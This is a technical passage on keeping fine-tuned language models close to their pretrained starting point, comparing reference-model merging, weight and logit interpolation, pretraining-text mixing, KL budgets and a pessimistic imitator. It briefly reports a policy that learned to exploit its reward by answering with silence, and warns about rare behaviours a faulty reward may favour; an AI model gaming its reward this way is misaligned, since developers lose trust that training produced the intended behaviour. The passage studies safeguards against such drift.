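Wolf and colleagues tested the moving version of the halfway rule, which they took from WARP, a method that repeatedly averages the weights of trained policies. Their policies began later rounds at a much larger KL from the SFT model because each new starting point included part of the previous drift. Elastic Reset, an older method, uses the initial model as a fixed reference point. It periodically replaces the current model with a running average of that model's parameters, then resets the average to the initial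 model.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, merge earlier checkpoints into the reference model instead of the starting model. After each round of iterative DPO, they compute

$$\theta^*=\sum_t\alpha_t\theta^{(t)},$$

where the $\theta^{(t)}$ are the parameters of the policies so far and the weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to 1. They choose the weights by training the merged model to favor preferred responses, while all the checkpoints stay frozen. An extra term rewards spreading the weight. Without it, almost all the weight went to one checkpoint, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

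A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for three rounds on conversations about helpfulness, with 10% of the preference labels randomly reversed in each round. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Reference model from round two on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of past policies | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
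| Learned weights | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

On prompts from another dataset, the model that used the latest policy as its reference fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round, while the model that used learned weights reached 58.7%. When all the labels were correct, merging also gave a higher final win rate, 70.8% compared with 63.9%. When Fu and Xue reversed 70% of the labels, both methods got worse from round to round.

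These are results about quality, since Fu and Xue do not report KL. The method does not guarantee bounded drift either. As an idealization, suppose that the reference averages the log-probabilities of $\pi_0$ and all later models equally, and that every round reaches its optimum for the same reward. The log-ratio after $T$ rounds is then

$$\frac{r}{\beta}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T\right).$$

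This sum has no limit, but it grows slowly. It is 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after a hundred, whereas resetting to the latest policy would give 10 and 100. The sum can grow faster with learned weights, because they are largest for the checkpoints that best separate preferred from rejected responses, and those may be the latest ones.

### Why nearby weights can give distant outputs

None of these methods directly limits KL, because KL depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability $\sigma(100w)$ and has a second parameter that does nothing. Moving $w$ from 0 to 0.05 raises the probability from 50% to 99.3%, a KL of 0.65 nats from the starting model, while moving the second parameter by 1,000 doesn't change the output. For the same reason, parameter distance was a poor guide to KL in Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment.

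A point between two models in weight space may not lie between them in behavior. In the earlier two-parameter toy example, two models gave identical outputs, but the model made by averaging their weights gave different ones.

Interpolating between outputs avoids this problem. If a model's response probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0^{1-w}\pi^w$, its KL from $\pi_0$ rises steadily as $w$ goes from 0 to 1 and never exceeds the KL of $\pi$ itself. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) approximates this by averaging the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. If the trained model is at the optimum for $\beta$, an equal average approximates the optimum for $2\beta$ without further training. The result is not exact for whole responses because each token's probabilities are renormalized separately. Deploying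 this method would also require running both models for every token.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Another way to keep a model close to its pretrained starting point is to continue next-token training on pretraining text during later stages, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) replaces the KL penalty with a similar term, next-token training on a fixed dataset. The method therefore doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory or sample new responses from the current model to estimate KL.

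Training on the text constrains the KL in the opposite direction, because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to what people wrote. It barely penalizes new behavior. Suppose a model starts to assign 10% probability to an output that had probability $e^{-1000}$ under $\pi_0$, and scales everything else down equally. Its loss on ordinary text rises by only 0.11 nats per document, while the usual KL from $\pi_0$ rises to about 100 nats.

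The prompts differ too. A model can keep predicting web pages well and still change greatly in conversations, because the chat format lets it distinguish conversations from web pages. Training on responses that $\pi_0$ wrote to chat prompts would solve this second problem but not the first. Pretraining text is therefore better suited to preventing forgetting than to bounding drift. Only developers who have the data can use it.

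### A budget that covers every stage

Developers could instead set one limit on KL from $\pi_0$ for the whole pipeline, measure that KL throughout, and stop training when it reaches the limit. The triangle inequality would no longer matter, because they would measure the total directly. In the earlier two-stage example, a limit of 10 nats would allow the first stage, at 0.99 nats, but stop the second long before it reached 499 nats.

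In their teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but it was too small to matter once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to stop that strategy kept the policy from learning at all. They therefore made this budget a hard limit by designing a network that takes the remaining budget as an input and cannot exceed it, and they raised the budget gradually during training. The policy stayed within the limit but still learned to answer with silence. It was built on top of a frozen pretrained model. Nobody appears to have tested such a budget across a pipeline with several stages.

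KL estimates from sampled tokens, the kind that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, easily miss rare responses. Developers need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses, and about three million for one that occurs once in a million. Missing such a behavior matters less for a budget on average KL, because a behavior that stays rare usually adds little to the average, but a single unseen response could exceed a budget on the maximum log-ratio.

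If every stage reached its exact optimum, developers could use the bound $\sum_t R_t/\beta_t$ to set the maximum distance in advance. To keep the total distance within 30 nats over ten stages with rewards up to 1, they would need $\beta=0.33$ in each stage. This calculation does not cover SFT or unconverged runs. A more reliable method would prevent each token's probability from rising above a fixed multiple of its probability under $\pi_0$. A multiple of 1.03 keeps every thousand-token response below 30 nats. But a token with a 1% probability under $\pi_0$ could never rise above 1.03%, so the model could hardly learn anything that depends on a few decisive tokens.

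A KL penalty to $\pi_0$ requires keeping $\pi_0$'s weights in memory throughout training and running it on every sampled response. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. If the penalty to the latest checkpoint stays too, training needs two frozen models. Checking the distance against a budget every few hundred steps takes much less memory and computation, but the model may exceed the budget between checks.

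**Chat prompts.** A pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it, so a penalty on distance from $\pi_0$ can discourage the trained model from answering at all. If $\pi_0$ answers like an assistant once in a thousand times, a model that always does so is at least 6.9 nats from it. Developers could keep the pretrained model as the reference but put a few example conversations before the prompt when they compute $\pi_0$'s probabilities. If this raised the rate to one in two, the minimum would fall to 0.69 nats. The distance would then depend on the examples, so they would have to stay the same in every stage.

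### An imitator that asks for help

All these remedies use the pretrained model or an early checkpoint as the anchor. Cohen and colleagues want to replace that anchor because a model that imitates people can give some probability to actions those people would never take. They propose a pessimistic imitator, which two of them helped develop in earlier work.

The imitator ranks hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave by their probability given the data. It keeps each hypothesis whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to that action.

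Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and an equally likely one gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and takes the third action 5% of the time. A policy that always takes the third action has a KL of only about 3 nats from that imitator. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, giving 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. Any policy that ever takes the third action has infinite KL from the pessimistic imitator.

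If $\alpha$ is small enough, the true hypothesis $\mu$ stays in the set forever with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, which implies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu),$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ is the pessimistic imitator. Any KL budget measured from the imitator therefore also holds for the demonstrators themselves. No other method here gives a guarantee about people instead of a model of them. It depends on choosing demonstrators who never do the thing in question, so a general crawl of the internet would be a poor source.

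A smaller $\alpha$ makes the guarantee safer but keeps more hypotheses in the set, so they disagree more often. If they disagree completely, the imitator can only ask for help. Earlier work proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time, so requests must become rare, though they may do so slowly. A probability that falls slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of actions would satisfy the theorem, and after a million actions the imitator could still be asking about 1% of the time.

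Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the exact imitator is impossible to compute and no good approximation exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step. They are reluctant to endorse using one where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### What an anchor prevents a model from learning

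The remedies differ in what they bound and in how much evidence supports them.

| Remedy | What it bounds | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second penalty to $\pi_0$ | Any response's gain, at $R/\beta_0$ nats, if rounds reach their optima | Earlier stages fade; two frozen models in memory | Proofs; no direct test on a language model |
| Restart from one checkpoint | Drift from a single run, which still needs its own limit | Repeated training | Four rounds with small models |
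| Weight interpolation or merging | Parameter distance, if one endpoint is fixed | Little extra computation | Three or four rounds with small models; gains in quality |
| Pretraining text | Loss on that text | Access to the data | Use in InstructGPT |
| KL budget from $\pi_0$ | Average KL on the prompts tested | Sampling, and memory for $\pi_0$ | One small experiment in a single stage |
| Pessimistic imitator | KL from the demonstrators | Requests for help | Proofs only |

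A strong anchor to $\pi_0$ also limits useful learning. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and $\pi_0$ produces a correct proof once in a million attempts. With two penalties and $\beta_0=0.1$, the success rate can't exceed 2.2%, however long training continues. Lowering $\beta_0$ to 0.05 raises this limit to 99.8%, but the same limit then applies to any equally rare behavior that a faulty reward scores just as highly.

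Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback in their own proposal, which they expect to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that a less restricted system could achieve. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the KL coefficient as a measure of how much the developer trusts the source of preferences. By that reasoning, a developer can use a weak anchor for mathematics with a reliable proof checker, but needs a stronger one with a reward model trained on a few thousand opinions. In a pipeline that uses both, a single value of $\beta_0$ would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.
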